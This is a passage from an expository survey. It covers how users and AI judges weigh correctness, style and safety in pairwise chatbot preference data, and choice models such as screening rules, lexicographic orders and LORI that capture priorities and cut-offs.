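In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed votes from LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Users enter their own prompts and vote for one of two responses, a tie or "both bad". The dataset has 135,634 votes on 53 models, from April to July 2025.

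To study correctness, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 select the maths prompts with a definite answer, which left 2,773 of 8,035. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then graded every response, and the researchers kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two graders agreed. Both responses were correct in 67 percent of these pairs. Only one was correct in 23 percent, or about 490 pairs, and users picked the correct response in 74 percent of those. The other 26 percent may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer.

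One explanation is that these users don't put correctness first. They may notice an error and still prefer the response because it is clearer or shorter. If we ignore ties, a 74 percent win rate corresponds to a logistic weight on correctness of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. A wrong answer would then be more likely to win whenever its style advantage was worth more than 1.05 points.

The other explanation is that users do put correctness first but often can't tell which answer is correct. If 48 percent of users could tell and always chose the correct answer, and the rest picked at random, the correct answer would also win 74 percent of the time. The share who could tell may be higher if the rest sometimes voted for a tie. When both answers were correct, users picked a winner only 56 percent of the time. If users who couldn't spot the error did the same, 64 percent of users must have spotted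 it, and the wrong answer won only about 10 percent of the votes.

Jung and colleagues found that users chose wrong answers on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots. These errors are hard to spot, so the finding supports the second explanation. But it comes from reading examples, not from comparing win rates on easy and hard problems. It also doesn't show whether the wrong answers that won had a better style.

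Grading mistakes may also account for some of the 26 percent. Suppose that in 3 percent of the pairs with two correct answers, both graders wrongly marked the same response as incorrect. About 44 of the 490 pairs would then be there by mistake, and users would have had no reason to prefer the response marked correct in those pairs. Removing them would raise the figure from 74 percent to between 76 and 79 percent.

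Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some users which answer is correct before they vote. If those users still chose it only about 74 percent of the time, they would be trading correctness for something else. If they chose it nearly 100 percent of the time, the original figure would mostly reflect errors that users had missed. Even then, users might only be giving correctness a very large weight, so researchers would also need to test pairs in which the wrong answer is much better in every other way.

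Leaderboard votes can depend heavily on style even if every user puts correctness first. In the maths sample, users picked a winner between two correct answers in about 38 percent of all pairs, while only 23 percent of pairs had one correct and one incorrect answer. A model that explains its answers well can therefore rank above a slightly more accurate one. MiniMax-M1 ranked first on maths votes but fourth on accuracy. Either a weighted sum or a strict priority for correctness, with style as the tie-breaker, could produce that result.

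The style data don't show which attribute users consider next. GPT-5.2 labelled half of the winning responses as concise and 48 percent as elaborate, which may mean users want different things. But without the same percentages for the losing responses, we can't tell whether either style helped a response win. Users also voted for a winner on 79 percent of simple greetings such as "hi there", even though the two replies often barely differed. Some votes between correct answers may be just as arbitrary.

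### Rules over what people perceive

A user who says she puts accuracy first must mean accuracy as she perceives it. An analyst usually has only measurements of the text, such as its length or how many numbers it contains. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show how much the difference between perceived qualities and measured features can matter.

The analysis uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated the importance of several attributes of AI responses on a scale from 0 to 100. They then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored each response from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven of the attributes, 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

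Chen and colleagues approximated each attribute with features of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words for factual content, and cautionary phrases for safety. People who said an attribute mattered more to them gave hardly any more weight to these text measures. The weight rose by an estimated average of 0.09 rating points for each standard deviation of stated importance (standard error 0.08).

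The result changed when Chen and colleagues used participants' perceptions. After each conversation, participants had rated the response they chose on each attribute, and the researchers averaged these ratings to build a profile of each of the 21 models. People who valued an attribute gave higher scores to models that other participants saw as strong on it. When the same analysis included both text measures and profiles, the average effect was 0.85 for the profiles and zero for the text measures.

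Most models that scored well on one attribute scored well on all of them, so the profiles might have captured only general quality. To check this, the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute. The average effect was then −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs, so people's stated priorities reflect something specific about what they reward. The effect is modest compared with the 52 points that one person's scores typically spanned within a single conversation.

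A strict rule over perceptions can look like a set of weak weights over text measures. Suppose a user always chooses the response that seems more factual, and ignores everything else. Let $L$ be the first response's lead in length and $N$ its lead in the density of numbers, both in standard deviations. Suppose her perception of its lead in factual content is

$$F = 0.3L + 0.2N + e,$$

where $e$ is everything else that affects her impression, and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She chooses the first response whenever $F$ is positive, so

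$$P(\text{first}) = \Phi(0.3L + 0.2N),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve very close to the logistic one.

This is exactly a compensatory model over length and numbers. If one response leads by two standard deviations on length and the other by one on numbers, the user picks the longer one 66 percent of the time. She decides by a single attribute every time and never makes a mistake by her own standard, but someone reading the fitted model might conclude that she trades numbers for length at a rate of three to two and makes many mistakes. More data would make the fitted weights more precise but wouldn't reveal her rule.

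How random she seems depends on how closely the measurements match her perceptions. If a measured lead and the perceived lead follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, they favour the same response with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The measure predicts her choice 53 percent of the time if the correlation is 0.1, 67 percent if it is 0.5 and 86 percent if it is 0.9. In PRISM, most of the text measures were only weakly associated with the perceptions they were meant to capture. Informational density had a standardised association of 0.01 with perceived factual content. Length, which was not among the attributes in the survey, had a stronger association of 0.09.

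People with different priorities can appear to have similar weights, partly because their priorities can favor the same feature. Longer responses seemed both more factual and better at covering several viewpoints, with an association of 0.09 in each case. A person who put factual content first and one who put a range of viewpoints first would therefore both tend to reward length. Across all participants, length was the strongest predictor of a response's score, with one extra standard deviation associated with 5.6 more rating points.

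PRISM can't show directly whether people apply strict rules to the attributes they perceive, because participants rated those attributes only for the response they chose. To test whether someone always picks the response that seems most factual to them, researchers would also need to know how factual the rejected responses seemed.

Participants' ratings suggest that most did not decide by a single attribute. After choosing a response, people rated how much each of the seven attributes had mattered, and the averages ranged from 62 for creativity to 83 for helpfulness and for fluency. If most people had decided by one attribute and reported this accurately, most of these averages would be much lower. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, and they may have credited the response they chose with every quality on the list. The ratings closely followed perceived performance, which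 fits either explanation.

The survey answers are no better for identifying a rule. Average importance was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual content and 87 for fluency. When people rate nearly everything as important, their ratings can't show whether they would give up any accuracy for fluency, or whether they require a minimum of either.

Knowing more about each person hardly improved predictions of their choices. A model with the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8 percent of response pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities gave no detectable gain. The largest gain from personal information, 0.13 percentage points, came from people's written comments on their other conversations, including requests for shorter or longer answers. A better shared model with no personal information gained 1.11 points.

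The better model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can represent cut-offs and interactions between features. Part of its advantage came from training on pairs instead of individual ratings. It scored 0.76 points higher than a linear model also trained on pairs, so cut-offs and other non-linear patterns that people share added little when the text measures were the only input. Many people could still use cut-offs of their own, because cut-offs in different places average out to a gradual slope.

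Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in several weights, especially on length, even though the gain from personal information was small. In units that adjust for how widely each person's scores vary, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9 percent of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. But estimates of a person's weights from one half of their conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half. Six ordinary conversations are too few to estimate someone's weights reliably, let alone to identify the rule behind them.

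### Agreement on attributes, disagreement on the winner

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about AI judges, but seven people also judged 23 pairs of responses. The researchers chose 21 of the pairs because the AI judges disagreed about them, and added two easier pairs as controls. For each pair, the raters gave an overall preference and compared the two responses on two or three attributes, which PRISM did not ask people to do. On the 21 disputed pairs, two raters agreed on an attribute 93 percent of the time, but on the overall winner only 58 percent of the time.

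In one pair, the responses answered a question about whether to buy a stand mixer with a tilting head or a lifting bowl. The first briefly recommended the lifting bowl because it was sturdier. The second recommended the tilting head and included a joke about getting buttercream on one's wrist. All seven raters found the first response more concise and the second more vivid and better at storytelling. Three preferred the first overall, three preferred the second, and one abstained.

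Different weights and different priorities explain the split equally well. Three raters may have given brevity more weight than storytelling and vividness combined, and the other three less. Alternatively, one group may have put brevity first and the other storytelling. The raters said only which response had more of each attribute, not how much more. A single pair like this doesn't show whether an even livelier story would have persuaded the raters who favored brevity.

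Attributes that the researchers didn't ask the human raters about may also have decided the vote. The two responses recommend different mixers, so some raters may have chosen the advice they agreed with. Of the 21 AI judges, 13 found the first response more factually accurate and one found the second more accurate. A human rater who put accuracy first might have agreed with the 13.

Cao and colleagues published each rater's votes, so we can check whether any rater followed the same simple priority across several pairs. All seven raters agreed on which response was more concise in five pairs, and on which was more direct in four others. The table shows how often each rater chose the more concise or more direct response in these pairs, excluding abstentions.

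| Rater | Chose the more concise response | Chose the more direct response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| 7 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 4 |

None of the seven raters chose the more concise response every time, so unless rater 2 made a mistake, none of them put conciseness strictly first in every pair. Raters 2 and 3 always chose the more direct response, which could mean that they put directness first, that they gave it a large weight, or that their choices matched by chance. If all seven raters had voted at random on the four pairs, there would be a 36 percent chance that at least one would choose the direct response all four times.

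The comparison also assumes that people use the same order for every kind of request. Someone may put directness first when asking for a reminder and warmth first when talking about a film. A longer study with the same design could test this by including several pairs for each kind of request and ratings of how large each difference is.

### Floors on harmlessness and neutrality

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes that AI responses should be as helpful as possible while keeping harmlessness and other secondary attributes above set thresholds. The paper calls this satisficing, although Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one.

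The evidence for a threshold comes from an experiment with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A language model generated 20 responses per prompt, and a separate reward model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. The researchers divided this range into six equal parts and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses in each part were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers concluded that exceeding a threshold such as −12 is enough.

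This shows that the reward model's scores agree with GPT-4's judgments. It doesn't show that people stop caring about harmlessness above −12, because nobody chose between responses. A percentage can't rise above 100, so the curve would have flattened near the top even if people were willing to give up some helpfulness to reduce the remaining risk from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Scoring above −12 also doesn't guarantee that a response is harmless, since up to one in ten such responses may still be harmful. The method's formal constraint requires only the expected score to reach the threshold, so it can be met by responses that score −4 half the time and −20 the other half, which average −12. A user who refuses harmful responses would reject many of those that score −20.

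The pairs that test for a threshold on accuracy would also work for harmlessness. Researchers could add pairs in which both responses pass the supposed threshold and are equally helpful, but one is clearly safer. A person who only requires responses to pass the threshold would have no preference between the two.

One of Cao and colleagues' cases comes close to such a pair. The question was how to care for one's mouth after a tooth extraction. One response recommended flossing and avoiding a dry mouth, and the other only advised seeing a professional. Six of the seven raters found the second response more cautious. Four raters preferred the first, two preferred the second, and one abstained. The four may have considered both responses safe enough or accepted some extra risk for a more specific answer. A few may not have noticed any risk.

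In PRISM, the average safety rating of the chosen responses was 85 out of 100, the highest of the seven attributes. If nearly all the available responses are safe enough, a floor on safety will rarely affect a choice, even if everyone applies one. A model fitted to such data could give safety almost no weight, just as weights fitted only to accurate responses fail to reveal a floor on accuracy. We would learn more from pairs in which one response is clearly unsafe.

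Votes on political questions allow a rough check of whether neutrality is another floor. Jung and colleagues looked at LMArena prompts about political or historical disputes and used three AI models to identify responses that took a side. In 81 votes with a winner, exactly one of the two responses took a side, and that response won 54 percent of the time. If every user had required neutrality and noticed when a response lacked it, that figure would be close to zero.

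Some users could still always reject a response that takes a side, but they cast at most 46 percent of these votes, because the other 54 percent went to responses that took one. With so few votes, that upper limit could plausibly be as high as 56 percent. The actual share may be far lower, since users can vote for a neutral response for many other reasons.

### Where a priority comes from

Raters may also put one attribute first because their instructions require it. Suppose a company tells its raters to reject any response with a factual error and then choose the clearest of the rest. If they follow the instructions, their choices will be non-compensatory, whatever they prefer as users. The data would reflect the company's decision to put accuracy first and would not show whether its customers agree.

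LMArena users vote for the response they prefer on their own prompts, while in other datasets the creators of a benchmark decide which response should win. Of the 17 sources that Cao and colleagues used, 11 have labels based on human or AI preferences and six have benchmark labels. Longer responses tend to win in Nectar, which has AI preference labels, and to lose in PPE Best-of-K, which has benchmark labels, so a single weight on length fitted to both datasets would not describe either one.

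The prompt can also impose a requirement. One user asked for a version of the sentence "We should all help the environment" that had more impact but kept its meaning. The first response warned about the unbearable cost of global warming, and the second called protecting the environment an unavoidable duty. Five of the seven raters found the first more persuasive, but only two preferred it and four preferred the second. Some may have rejected the first because it changed the subject to climate change. If so, they were enforcing the user's condition that the meaning stay the same, and they might choose the more persuasive text in another task.

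The result was clearer for a control pair whose prompt asked how to reach 1,000 with eight 8s, using only addition. One response used multiplication and subtraction. The other used only addition, but its sum, 888 + 88 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8, contains nine 8s and comes to 1,008. All seven raters chose the second response, but they might have done so without applying a strict rule, since it was also shorter and simpler.

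Researchers could separate imposed priorities from raters' own by showing the same raters similar pairs of outputs with and without the instruction to put accuracy first. If raters put accuracy first only when told to, the priority comes from the instruction. If they do so both times, the priority is probably their own, though an earlier instruction can affect later choices. Starting some raters without the instruction would reduce that problem.

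An imposed priority isn't necessarily a flaw in the data. A hospital may have good reasons to make raters reject every response with a wrong dose, even if some patients wouldn't notice the error. But the hospital wrote this rule into its instructions, so it doesn't need to infer it from the raters' choices.

### AI judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare responses. Two of Cao and colleagues' sources, Nectar and UltraFeedback, contain AI preferences. A model trained on such data may learn how AI judges combine attributes, which may differ from how people combine them.

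Cao and colleagues had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes. For each judge, they fitted a logistic model that predicted its overall choices from its attribute judgments. The models predicted about 82 percent of held-out choices. Each judge's weights were similar when estimated from different parts of the data, but weights varied considerably between judges. For instance, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

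Cao and colleagues warn that a good linear fit doesn't show that the judges combine attributes linearly. A lexicographic rule, which considers attributes in a strict order of priority, could fit just as well. The data record only which response has more of an attribute, and steep enough weights on such comparisons reproduce any lexicographic order. Stable weights don't show that the judges combine attributes linearly either, since a lexicographic judge's choices would also produce similar weights on similar data.

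Cao and colleagues looked at cases in which two AI judges each gave clear answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time. As with the mixer, the disagreement could reflect different weights, different priorities, or attributes on which one of the judges gave no clear answer.

The researchers also gave four judges a rubric of six criteria. All four then agreed with the reference labels more often, by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. But a linear model based on their original attribute judgments predicted their overall choices less well, by 2.6 to 3.5 points. The judges may have started to apply some criteria as strict conditions, or the rubric may have changed how they assessed the attributes. Since a rubric lists criteria without a rule for resolving conflicts between them, two judges can follow it and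 still make different trade-offs.

The evidence of a lexicographic rule is clearer when AI models reason about someone else's preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. If someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to d, the ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have a and d or b and c. The first bundle is better if the four items are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1 (11 to 5), but the second is better if they are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1 (17 to 11).

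The ranking doesn't contain enough information to determine which bundle is better. But GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, and compared the next-best items if there was a tie. They did so even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

An AI agent that shops or negotiates for a user could make a serious mistake this way, such as giving up twenty good items for one slightly better one. But the results don't show that AI judges compare responses lexicographically. The models were given only a ranking, not how much better one item was than another, so they would have had to invent values to compute a weighted sum. A judge that reads two full responses can assess the size of each difference.

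The same models behaved differently when they had to decide from a partial list of comparisons whether one item was preferred to another. When the list didn't determine the answer, Claude and Gemini sometimes counted how many other items each of the two beat, which isn't a lexicographic rule. On some tasks, the models were more likely to recognise that a question had no answer if "not enough information" was among the options, so their assumptions depend partly on the wording of the question.

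AI models can also change their order of preference from one answer to the next. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in sets of 50 items, such as jokes or people in moral dilemmas. They repeated each comparison with different wordings and with the items in both orders. They tested whether a single ranking with independent random errors could explain the choices. Under such a ranking, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

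The choices broke this condition far more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings, with one drawn at random for each comparison, often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. For Gemma 4 31B, however, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, though not for the jokes.

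A model that considered a different attribute first each time would produce choices like these. The user who eliminated responses by randomly drawn aspects would fail the same test. But the mixture model allows any ranking, including one based on a weighted sum, so researchers would have to check whether each ranking follows a single attribute, such as a person's age or the length of a joke, to show that an AI judge decides by one attribute at a time.

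## How to fit a model with priorities and cut-offs

An analyst who suspects that a user has a cut-off can add a single term to the weighted sum. Other models depart further from the linear one by removing unacceptable options before weighing the rest, learning an order of priorities, or learning a separate curve for each attribute. These models generally need more choices from each person, and in published tests on real choices they have often predicted little better than linear weights.

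### Adding a pass-or-fail term

Suppose a user has weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for brevity but also objects to any response with an accuracy below 5. Her score for a response is then

$$U = 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.25 \times \text{brevity} - p \times [\text{accuracy} < c],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if accuracy is below the cut-off $c$ and 0 otherwise. With $c = 5$ and a penalty $p$ of 3.5, a response with accuracy 3 and brevity 10 drops from 4.0 to 0.5, while one with 5 on both keeps its score of 3.75. The second response's chance of winning rises from 44 to 96 percent.

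The penalty $p$ measures how strict the cut-off is. If $p$ is 1, dropping from 5 to 4 on accuracy lowers a response's score by 1.5 points, but a brevity rating six points higher makes up for it, so the user has a steep trade-off rather than a refusal. If $p$ is above 2, every passing response outscores every failing one, because brevity can put a failing response ahead by at most 2.5 points and its lower accuracy takes away at least 0.5. The logistic model still allows for slips. With a penalty of 3.5, a response rated 4 on accuracy and 10 on brevity is chosen over one rated 5 and 0 in 18 percent of choices.

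For any fixed cut-off, the new term is a yes/no attribute, and ordinary logistic regression can estimate its weight. With whole-number scores, the analyst can fit the model once for each $c$ from 1 to 10 and keep the version that makes the observed choices most probable. If the user never picks a failing response, $p$ has no finite estimate unless the software penalizes large weights, and the estimate then depends on the size of that penalty.

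Most pairs don't help locate the cut-off. Cut-offs of 4 and 5 differ only in how they treat a response with an accuracy of exactly 4, so the analyst can distinguish them only with pairs that contain one such response. Suppose the true cut-off is 5, both attributes take whole-number values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the analyst already knows the weights and the penalty. The analyst then needs about 75 random pairs, on average, before the choices are a hundred times as probable under a cut-off of 5 as under one of 4. Ruling out a cut-off of 6 takes about as many, but the analyst can use the same pairs for both.

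Well-chosen pairs are much more efficient than random ones. When this user chooses between (5, 1) and (4, 10), where the first number is accuracy, she takes the more accurate response 85 percent of the time if her cut-off is 5 and 15 percent of the time if it is 4. Four such choices give about as much information as 75 random ones. Four more choices, between (6, 1) and (5, 10), distinguish a cut-off of 6 from 5 in the same way. Five or more choices of each kind would allow for some mistakes by the user.

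You can't pinpoint a cut-off within a range where no options fall, however many choices you collect. If every response in the data has an accuracy of either 3 or less, or 7 or more, then cut-offs of 4, 5, 6 and 7 all make the same predictions.

### Screening before weighing

As the penalty grows, a failing response's chance of beating a passing one shrinks towards zero. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, set it to exactly zero. In their model, a person screens out the unacceptable options and then chooses among the rest by utility, with some random error. If that error is logistic, the chance of choosing option $i$ is

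$$P(i) = \frac{s_i\, e^{U_i}}{\sum_j s_j\, e^{U_j}},$$

where $U_i$ is the weighted score and $s_i$ is 1 if the option passes the screen and 0 if it fails. The screen can be conjunctive or disjunctive. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded choices.

The weights now describe only how the person trades off attributes when choosing among acceptable options. In a conjunctive screen, a cut-off at the bottom of an attribute's scale means the person doesn't screen on that attribute.

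The four responses, A to D, have weighted sums of 5.8, 7.1, 7.5 and 7.0. Without a screen, C has the highest score and a 41 percent chance of being chosen under the logistic model. If the user requires an accuracy of at least 7, C and D drop out, leaving B with a 79 percent chance and A with 21 percent.

Gilbride and Allenby applied their model to camera choices and estimated that 58 percent of people screened on one feature, 33 percent on two and 2 percent on three, while 8 percent didn't screen at all, according to *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007). Most people who screened used only one cut-off, which is a good reason to try one before trying several.

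If a screen allows no errors, one mistaken choice can rule out the correct floor. When a user with a floor of 5 misreads a response and picks one with an accuracy of 4 over one that passes, the likelihood of a floor at 5 becomes zero, however many other choices support it. Jedidi and Kohli (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers*, list the lack of an error model among the differences between this approach and their own. A large but finite penalty avoids the problem because it allows for an occasional mistake.

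### Requiring enough acceptable attributes

Jedidi and Kohli make the screening rule itself probabilistic. In their model, an option is acceptable if it is satisfactory on at least $t$ of its $m$ attributes. The rule is disjunctive when $t = 1$ and conjunctive when $t = m$. The person isn't always sure what counts as satisfactory, so each level of each attribute has its own probability of being satisfactory. For a stove, a price of \$2,000 may always be satisfactory, \$5,000 never, and \$3,500 some of the time.

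Let $\eta_k$ be the probability that the option's level on attribute $k$ is acceptable, and let $\theta(k, s)$ be the probability that at least $s$ of the attributes from $k$ to $m$ are acceptable. Considering attribute $k$ first gives

$$\theta(k, s) = \eta_k\, \theta(k+1, s-1) + (1-\eta_k)\, \theta(k+1, s).$$

The first term covers the case where attribute $k$ is acceptable, which leaves $s-1$ still to find. The second covers the case where it isn't. The recursion stops when $s$ reaches 0, where the probability is 1, or exceeds the number of attributes left, where it is 0. The chance that the person accepts option $i$ is $\pi_i = \theta(1, t)$, and the likelihood of a set of accept-or-reject decisions is

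$$L = \prod_i \pi_i^{y_i} (1-\pi_i)^{1-y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the person accepted option $i$ and 0 if not.

For example, suppose a response's accuracy is acceptable with probability 0.9, its completeness with probability 0.6 and its brevity with probability 0.3. A user accepts the response 97 percent of the time if they need at least one acceptable attribute, 67 percent if they need at least two, and 16 percent if they need all three. An attribute influences which options the person accepts only if its probability of being acceptable differs between levels. The analyst fits the model once for each value of $t$ and keeps the best.

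Jedidi and Kohli assume that people fall into a few groups whose members share a rule, and estimate each group's size and probabilities together instead of estimating a separate rule for each person. In their first application, 175 battery buyers each looked at 32 descriptions of batteries and marked the ones they would consider. The fitted model had three groups. One group, with only nine people, decided by price alone, accepting almost any battery at the regular price and none that cost 25 percent more. The largest group, with 109 people, would usually consider a battery costing 50 percent more if it had all the new features.

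The model correctly predicted 90 percent of held-out decisions, compared with 89 percent for a logistic regression with three groups. Always guessing "consider" would have been right 82 percent of the time. Jedidi and Kohli say the benefit of their model is insight into how people decide, not better prediction.

However, two models that fit equally well can make different predictions about new options. In *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, Kohli and Jedidi (2005) fitted the same kind of rule to 569 breast tumours, using seven characteristics of their cells to predict which were malignant. Both this rule and a logistic regression classified 94.2 percent correctly. They then considered a tumour with low values on two of the characteristics that best indicated cancer and high values on the other five. The logistic regression gives it a 0.16 percent chance of being malignant. Kohli and Jedidi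 report a chance above 61 percent under the subset rule, but they got this by adding two probabilities. Their own recursion gives about 54 percent, which is still more than 300 times the logistic estimate. The data contained no such tumour, so they could not be used to tell which model was right.

A subset rule and a standard logit model also fitted 326 people's choices of personal computers about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The logit model predicted that one brand would gain 29 percentage points of market share if it cut its price from high to low, while the subset rule predicted a gain of 9 points.

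Fitting these rules to choices between options requires letting people choose none of them. Kohli and Jedidi point out that otherwise the data never show when an option is unacceptable, and the acceptance probabilities have no fixed scale. For chatbot responses, a "both bad" button like LMArena's provides this information, while a forced choice between two responses does not. The best pairs for estimating weights also aren't necessarily the best for finding a screen. *Efficient Choice Designs for a Consider-Then-Choose Model* gives a method for building sets of options for people who screen first and weigh afterwards.

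### Learning an order of priorities

Some users' choices depend more on which attribute comes first than on where a cut-off lies. Yee and colleagues developed a way to find the order that best fits a person's rankings. They describe each option by yes/no features, so a lexicographic rule is a list of these features in order of priority, each marked as wanted or rejected.

The best order is the one that contradicts the fewest of the person's recorded preferences. Checking every order quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows. With 16 features there are about 21 trillion orders, and allowing each feature to be wanted or rejected multiplies that by 65,536.

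Yee and colleagues found a shortcut. Suppose a user's list starts with "cites a source" and "has no factual errors", in either order. These two features leave a pair of responses undecided only if the responses match on both. The order of the two doesn't affect which pairs remain undecided, so it doesn't affect how many mistakes the third feature will add. If $J(S)$ is the smallest number of contradictions possible when the features in set $S$ come first, then

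$$J(S) = \min_{i \in S} \left[ J(S \setminus i) + c(S \setminus i,\, i) \right],$$

where $S \setminus i$ is the set without feature $i$ and $c(S \setminus i, i)$ is the number of contradictions that $i$ adds when it comes next. The program starts with single features and builds up to the full set. It has to consider only 65,536 sets for 16 features, and took under two seconds per person on a laptop. Yee and colleagues estimated that checking every order of 16 features on the same machine would take 14 years, even if the program already knew whether each feature was wanted or rejected. The mathematical structure behind the shortcut is a greedoid, which gives the method its name.

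They tested it on 339 students who evaluated 32 smartphones, and on older data in which 201 people rated 16 computers. They then predicted how the same people ranked new products, and compared the results with two methods of estimating a weighted sum. One was a Bayesian logit model that pools information across people. The other, LINMAP, finds weights for each person by linear programming.

| Held-out predictions | Priority order | Bayesian weights | LINMAP weights |
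|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones, pairs in the right order | 74.5% | 74.3% | 73.7% |
| Smartphones, first choice out of four | 59.7% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Computers, pairs in the right order | 79.0% | 82.7% | 73.4% |
| Computers, first choice out of four | 68.6% | 69.2% | 59.7% |

The priority order was clearly better at predicting first choices of smartphones, and the Bayesian weights were clearly better at ordering pairs of computers. LINMAP fitted the original smartphone rankings best, matching 96.9 percent of pairs against 95.5 percent for the priority order. But it predicted new rankings slightly worse, a typical sign of overfitting.

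Priority orders look stronger when compared with capped weights. Yee and colleagues also fitted Bayesian weights in which no feature could count more than four times as much as any other. The priority order predicted pairs better than these weights for 56 percent of the smartphone group and 58 percent of the computer group, and worse for 43 and 25 percent. This comparison helps show how people choose, but an analyst who wants to predict choices has no reason to impose the cap. Without it, the priority order did at least as well as the weights for 49 percent of the smartphone group and 62 percent of the computer group.

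The task given to students also affected the results. Some ranked all 32 phones. Others picked out the phones they would consider, six or seven on average, and ranked only those. The priority order fitted to the full rankings predicted 81 percent of new pairs correctly, compared with 69 percent for the shorter task. But a full ranking yields 496 pairs, while the shorter task yields only 183 on average. The full ranking also took students without a sorting tool nearly nine minutes, while the shorter task took under four. When Yee and colleagues refitted the full rankings with half of the phones left out, accuracy dropped by only three percentage points.

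### Priorities with a tolerance for small gaps

The greedoid method needs a list of yes/no features. Hüyük and colleagues developed LORI (Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference) for attributes on a continuous scale. It learns two or more scores in order of priority, and the second matters only when the options' first scores are too close to tell apart. Each score can be a weighted sum or another function of the measured attributes, so the analyst doesn't have to know in advance what the person puts first.

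For score $r_i$, the chance that option $x$ is noticeably better than option $y$ is

$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \left( r_i(x) - r_i(y) - \varepsilon_i \right)}}.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ is the gap at which this chance reaches 50 percent, and $\alpha_i$ controls how consistent the person is. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the chance that $y$ is noticeably better. What remains is the chance of a tie, $P(x \equiv_i y)$. The probability of choosing $x$ is then

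$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(x \succ_i y) \prod_{j<i} P(x \equiv_j y).$$

$x$ wins if it is noticeably better on the first score, or ties on the first and is noticeably better on the second, and so on. With a single score and no tolerance, this is the ordinary logistic choice model.

Suppose a user puts accuracy first with a tolerance of 1 point, then considers brevity with no tolerance, and $\alpha$ is 4 for both. One response is 2 points briefer than the other. If the longer response leads by 3 points on accuracy, it almost always wins. If it leads by half a point, the two tie on accuracy 88 percent of the time, and the longer one wins 12 percent. At a lead of exactly 1 point, each wins about half the time.

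LORI can also learn a floor. If the first score is accuracy or 5, whichever is lower, then every accuracy of 5 or more counts the same, and the second score decides between responses that pass. Hüyük and colleagues did this in a simulated cancer treatment, where doctors wanted an average white blood cell count of at least 5 and then the smallest tumour. They replaced the sharp corner at 5 with a smooth bend so that the software could estimate the floor.

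LORI, trained on 1,000 simulated preferences between courses of treatment, correctly predicted 92.4 percent of another 1,000, compared with 89.1 percent for a similar model with a single linear score. But LORI's accuracy varied by 2.7 points between the five runs, nearly as much as its 3.3-point lead. The simulated preferences came from LORI's own formula, so the test shows only that the method can recover a rule with priorities and cut-offs when one exists. When the preferences came from a single weighted sum instead, the two models scored 96.9 and 97.0 percent, so LORI's extra flexibility did no measurable harm.

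In a second example, Hüyük and colleagues fitted both models to almost 2.5 million comparisons implied by the allocation of donated livers in the United States in 2019. The attributes were how urgently each patient needed a transplant and how many days of life it would add. In the single-score model, one day of need counted as much as about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the gap. In LORI, when one patient's need was greater by more than about 65 days, no difference in benefit would make the other patient the more likely choice. This matches the American practice of offering livers to the sickest patients first. But Hüyük and colleagues didn't report how well either model predicted held-out allocations, so the example doesn't show that LORI was more accurate.

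### A separate curve for each attribute

The models described so far require the analyst to decide whether to look for a cut-off or an order. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, let the data determine how a person treats each attribute. Their model first applies an "editing rule" to each attribute, a function $h_k$ that turns the raw value into a contribution to the choice. It then adds the contributions and compares the totals:

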